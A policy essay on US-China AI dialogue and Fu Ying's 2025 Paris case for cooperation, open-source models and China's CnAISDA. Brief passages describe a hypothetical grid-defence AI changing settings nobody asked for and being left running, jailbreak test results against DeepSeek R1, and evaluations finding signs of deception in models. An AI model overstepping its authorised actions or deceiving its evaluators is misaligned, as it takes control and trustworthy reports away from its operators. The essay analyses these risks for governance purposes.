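Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official AI talks in November 2023. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no decisions or joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), blame a mismatch between the delegations: Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the Track II dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

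That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to start within four to eight weeks and to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The dialogue hadn't started by early September, when Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, urged both governments to hurry and noted that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda.

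The formal announcement came later that month in two versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised an exchange by the end of November and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but specialists use it for machines that far surpass people, so a glossary entry for the term would have helped.

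Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 20th, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article "The AI arms race has a new front", China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already said much the same in Shanghai in July.

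Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" is a weak word, because someone who switches on a targeting program in the morning is involved in everything it does that day, even if they confirm none of its strikes. That would not meet either team's glossary definition of human control.

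### Did the talks cause any of this?

The hosts and their funder come closest to claiming credit for the nuclear statement. Kahl said at the webinar that the teams had found that they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the American half of the glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

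The April 2024 commentary is better evidence. It lists human control of nuclear weapons among the teams' shared understandings seven months before Lima, so they didn't just attach themselves to a success afterwards. But this doesn't show that they caused it. The US government had already committed itself, in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human in the loop. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Their argument is a little more credible because Brookings published it even though it undercuts the best claim for Brookings' own dialogue.

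The dialogue may still have helped the Americans learn that Beijing was willing to make such a statement. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese policies, so a private channel could have been useful. Confirming that the dialogue helped would require a document or an account from an official who was involved.

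The claim about Geneva is weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Track II talks with helping to lay the groundwork for the meeting. They may have made the idea of official talks more acceptable. But although the experts had held nine rounds on terms and agendas, the two governments still arrived with the wrong mix of people and different expectations, so whatever the experts had learned about talking to each other didn't reach the officials in time.

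The decision of May 2026 has a simpler explanation. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly. The official agenda resembles the dialogue's recent work on non-state actors, and the September incident channel resembles Chan's hotline, but many people were worried about the same dangers by then, and hotlines are an old idea.

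Qi writes that Track II talks on military AI have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. Such impact is plausible, since Kahl and other American members have served in government and CISS does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry. But the talks are secret, which makes their influence hard to trace. David Edelman, another American member, sees governments' "total deniability" about what such talks produce as an advantage. Outsiders therefore can't expect much proof, but they have no reason to assume influence that nobody has documented.

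### Trust or interest?

Many of the strongest criticisms of the dialogue come from its own members. Participants may be unable to speak freely or with authority. Xiao writes that experts need to be able to disagree without fear of political consequences or trouble with future travel, which suggests that some have this fear now. The Chinese team has included retired officers, but when an audience member at the webinar asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differ, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one on the panel or in the dialogue could speak directly for either military.

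Verification is another problem, partly because outsiders can't see a weapon's software. Kahl points out that the same AI can run in civilian and military networks, and that inspections thorough enough to find it might expose military secrets. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member who works on cybersecurity, saw states in that field agree on norms they couldn't verify and end up accusing each other of breaking them.

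Qi writes that the United States and China are both investing heavily in military AI and that neither is likely to give up an advantage voluntarily. Seven years of talks haven't visibly changed this. A sceptic could also argue that friendly meetings make the competition look better managed than it is.

Edelman and Hass replied to such doubts in July 2026. Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", because neither country wants to stumble into a war. He added that outside experts can spend a hundred hours exploring an idea, which busy officials can't, and that governments are free to ignore the result. Hass said that some rounds seem to achieve nothing while others make progress.

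Xiao hasn't always agreed that interest is enough. In her part of the 2025 paper, she called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". By September 2026 she was asking only for a "minimum level of mutual confidence", and she advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Many in Washington would see such restraint as a concession to China in exchange for talks.

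Edelman's argument works well for measures that a country would want even if it completely distrusted the other. Checking that a message from Beijing isn't a deepfake protects Washington whatever Beijing intends, and giving advance notice of a drone exercise protects the country running the exercise from a panicked response. The argument works less well for limits that require giving up a military advantage, because each side gains by cheating. Kahl's rule for encounters at sea and in the air is one of the harder cases, since a pilot can't see whether a person or a program controls the other aircraft's weapons.

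## What did she argue in Paris in 2025, and does the argument hold?

In February 2025, Fu made her case for cooperation in Paris, at a side event to the AI Action Summit of governments and companies. The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, hosted the event, called "Governing in the Age of AI". John McDermid of the University of York recalls in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025) that he couldn't remember ever being among so many current and former ministers. Fu sat on a panel about the science of AI safety with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Alondra Nelson, an AI policy adviser in the Biden administration.

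Fu argued that hostility between the United States and China makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI. She also argued that open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are safer because people find their flaws sooner. And she said China now had an equivalent of an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### How the accounts differ

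The accounts disagree even about the date. CISS and the *South China Morning Post*'s reporter, Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, give Monday 10 February, the first day of the summit. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2025) and techUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025) put the event a day earlier, on Sunday the 9th. Sunday is more likely. By dinner time in Paris it was already Monday in Beijing, which may explain the difference.

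The panel became known mainly through the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" report, said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages long, and admitted she hadn't finished it. The BBC called the exchanges "heated", but the remarks it quotes are fairly mild. CISS called the discussion "lively" in English and serious yet humorous in Chinese, but left out the jokes. In its version, Fu says only that the report received much attention in China and that one sentence in it was thought-provoking. Neither the BBC nor CISS reports anything Nelson said.

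CISS also left out Fu's more useful comments, reported by the BBC, that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems" and that "risky stuff occurs" when development is rapid. CISS has only a blander sentence about risks and challenges emerging. The BBC left out her criticism of American technology restrictions and a story about Henry Kissinger, both prominent in CISS's account and in Fu's own article for the *South China Morning Post*. The BBC's account therefore emphasises her mockery of a safety report and her regret about the state of relations, whereas CISS presents her as a diplomat defending China and blaming Washington.

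None of these is a transcript. CISS drew on what Fu said throughout the summit, including at a closed-door dinner after the panel. Zhao describes the panel itself as closed-door, so some of Zhao's quotations may come from the dinner.

### Would cooperation keep AI under control?

Fu sorts worries about AI into three levels. The first is problems with AI already in use, for example in finance or healthcare. The second is what more advanced AI might do in future. The third is geopolitics, which she includes because it prevents countries from working together on the other two.

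To illustrate this, she said she had told Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, the machines would be more likely to win.

The strength of this claim varies with the version:

- In Zhao's report, the two countries "can always find a way to control the machine" if they cooperate.
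- In CISS's English account, "we'll find a way".
- In Fu's article, they "should be able to find a way".
- In the Chinese account, it should be possible for people to control the machines, and hostility would probably raise the machines' chances.

It's unclear when she said it to Kissinger. Her article links the conversation to the China Development Forum, a Beijing conference usually held in March. They may instead have spoken at the New Economy Forum that November, although neither the published notes of her talk there nor her *Horizons* essay mentions machines winning. She may have added the line in the discussion after her talk, said it at another meeting, or made the wording stronger since. The idea certainly dates from 2019, but the only source for the wording is her recollection.

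Fu doesn't explain step by step how rivalry would help the machines, but it could do so in two ways. A country that fears falling behind may release a system before testing it properly, and a country that uses AI against an enemy will be reluctant to switch it off. Suppose a program that defends a power grid against hackers starts changing settings nobody asked it to change. In peacetime, its operators could shut it down for a week and investigate. During a conflict, shutting it down would leave the grid open to attack, so they might let it run.

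Her other argument is weaker. She says combining America's frontier AI and capital with China's factories and vast market would be the best path to safe and responsible AI, a version of her 2019 point that the two countries' strengths complement each other. But American capital and Chinese factories would mostly spread AI faster, and she says herself that risky things happen when the pace is rapid.

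Cooperation alone wouldn't be enough. Controlling advanced AI is partly a technical problem, and two friendly governments could still fail to solve it. Companies also race against others in their own country, and better relations between the US and China wouldn't stop that.

Some safety measures can spread without a deal between the US and Chinese governments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely follow those made in Seoul by developers from around the world. But they also found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and that none of their Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

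Gene editing is a more encouraging case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind after an international outcry, and many of its biosafety rules now resemble Western ones, at least on paper. Foreign pressure helped, but China and the United States didn't have to settle their relationship first.

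Cooperation does become necessary when each side's caution depends on the other's, as when American companies would pause a dangerous system only if Chinese companies did the same. The *Foreign Affairs* article proposes a narrow kind of cooperation. The two countries would discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to build filters around the models, but keep their specific attack methods and the models' inner workings secret. They would go on competing, as Boeing and Airbus do under shared safety standards. Xiao Qian made a similarly limited case in September 2026, writing that dialogue can't end the competition but can help manage shared risks.

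The cautious Chinese version of Fu's claim, that hostility makes losing control more likely, is therefore probably right. The stronger versions are overstated. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a similar claim in October 2026, when he said the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

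### The American restrictions

Fu blames Washington for the lack of cooperation. She writes in her article that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" have poisoned the atmosphere. The Chinese account describes these efforts more harshly, as a blockade and suppression. Later that week she told French journalists that AI "should not be used to promote hegemony", according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). She also rejected the word "competition", as she did in Munich that month.

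Some evidence supported her complaint that Washington wasn't interested. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that Singer and colleagues quote. China signed the summit's final declaration and the United States didn't, although signing a declaration of general principles requires very little of a country.

The American case for the restrictions is about security. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it argued that China would use the chips to build advanced weapons and speed up military decisions. The same chips can train a medical program or one that picks targets, and the seller can't control which. Singer and colleagues describe a similar American worry that joint research could accidentally improve technology with military uses. The worry is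 plausible, because one member of China's safety network, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also does testing for the military industry.

Fu doesn't answer this argument. She treats the restrictions as attempts to hold China back and doesn't say which of them, if any, a worried rival could reasonably impose. The security case for restricting chips is strong, but the case for restricting conversations between safety researchers is much weaker, and her argument would be better if she separated the two.

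In March 2025, a month after the panel, Washington put another member of the network, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, for example. The listing bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Elmgren and colleagues note that it doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so they expect researchers to be wary. A measure that Washington justifies by military ties can therefore also discourage the safety work that Fu wants.

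Hostility between the two countries hasn't ruled out official talks, though. In June 2026, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) still accused American institutions, companies and politicians of erecting barriers to cooperation. That autumn, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Around the same time, the two governments held their AI dialogue and made it a standing arrangement, as Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reported.

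### Are open-source models safer?

Fu told the panel that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". DeepSeek had released its R1 model three weeks earlier, and OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology, reports that both American and Chinese speakers at the summit favoured open source.

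Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models. But he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, doesn't share its code. Fu acknowledges in her article that open source carries risks. They agreed that openness helps both criminals and people looking for flaws, but disagreed about which effect matters more.

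Fu's argument works best for ordinary software. Someone reads the code, finds a bug and reports it, the developer fixes it, and users install the update. But an AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like code. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data or training code. Outsiders can test such a model thoroughly and study its internal workings, but they can't check what data it was trained on.

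Fixing an open model's flaws is a bigger problem than finding them. The developer can train a safer version, but the old one stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it, and a criminal has no reason to update. Criminals can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and the developer may never know. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once and block users who abuse it.

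In American government tests, a later version of R1 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. When testers used standard tricks to get around its safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These figures come from a government that competes with China, and they measure how well DeepSeek trained one model rather than the effect of openness. A closed model with the same training would probably be vulnerable to the same tricks. The figures support Fu's argument a little, because anyone, including a rival government, can download the model and look for such flaws. But they support Bengio's more, because finding the flaws didn't remove them from the copies already in use.

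Chinese authorities share some of his concern. In the AI safety framework they published in September 2025, they warn that open-source models make it easier for misuse to spread. In her *Horizons* essay, Fu cites this framework as part of China's "relatively comprehensive regulatory system" but doesn't mention the warning. She praises open-source models for a different reason, that they help restrain monopolies. That may be true, but it is an argument about economic power, and weakening a monopoly doesn't prevent someone from using the same model to make a poison.

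Bengio's report discusses a better way to compare the two sides, using marginal risk, which is how much more harm an open model makes possible than alternatives such as closed models. If a model only helps people write slightly better scam emails, the added risk may be small and Fu's argument may hold. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the harm from one success could outweigh the benefit of all the flaws that volunteers find. The case for openness therefore gets weaker as models become more capable.

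Fu may accept this. The Chinese account limits her defence of open source to "the present stage", a phrase the English account omits. But she didn't say which capabilities should lead a developer to keep a model closed.

### Is CnAISDA an AI safety institute?

When someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu replied that it now had an equivalent. She meant the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that launched at another side event that week. She joked that there were lots of institutes already, and said a network would let everyone take part and share knowledge.

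Her position with CnAISDA is informal. Singer and colleagues call her CnAISDA's "clear public champion", though they note that its website doesn't mention her. They also point out that its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its English name puts "safety" first. The different order may be meant to suit each audience.

Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is the main test of her claim. They found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it showed few signs of taking on work at home, such as testing advanced models. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, so calling it "equivalent" is wrong by that comparison.

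But Britain isn't the only comparison. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and when France and India announced theirs, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's launch document does address catastrophic risk. It proposes warning thresholds for systems that could threaten humanity's existence, and wants the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". (This fits badly with Fu's defence of open source, since nobody can call back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.)

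Fu could also point out that CnAISDA's members test models even if the network doesn't. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of deception in several. Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the newsletter ChinAI. This is real work, but both institutions existed before CnAISDA, so their tests don't show that the network adds any capacity.

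The claim makes more sense as diplomacy. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and that CnAISDA was China's bid for a seat. For that, China needed a body that foreign institutes would accept as their counterpart, whether or not it ran a laboratory. In her later essay, Fu writes that China set up CnAISDA "to foster international exchange" and mentions dialogues with the United States, Britain and Singapore, but no testing.

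Since then CnAISDA has mostly continued to hold meetings. At one in Shanghai in July 2026, which CISS co-hosted, more than 70 people discussed how to test frontier models and recognise each other's safety standards. Guests came from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The computer scientist Andrew Yao presented new ways of testing models automatically, but his team at Tsinghua had developed them. CnAISDA promised to advance research on evaluation, so it may yet take on the role Fu gave it in Paris. To match the British institute, it would need its own testers and access to Chinese companies' most advanced models.
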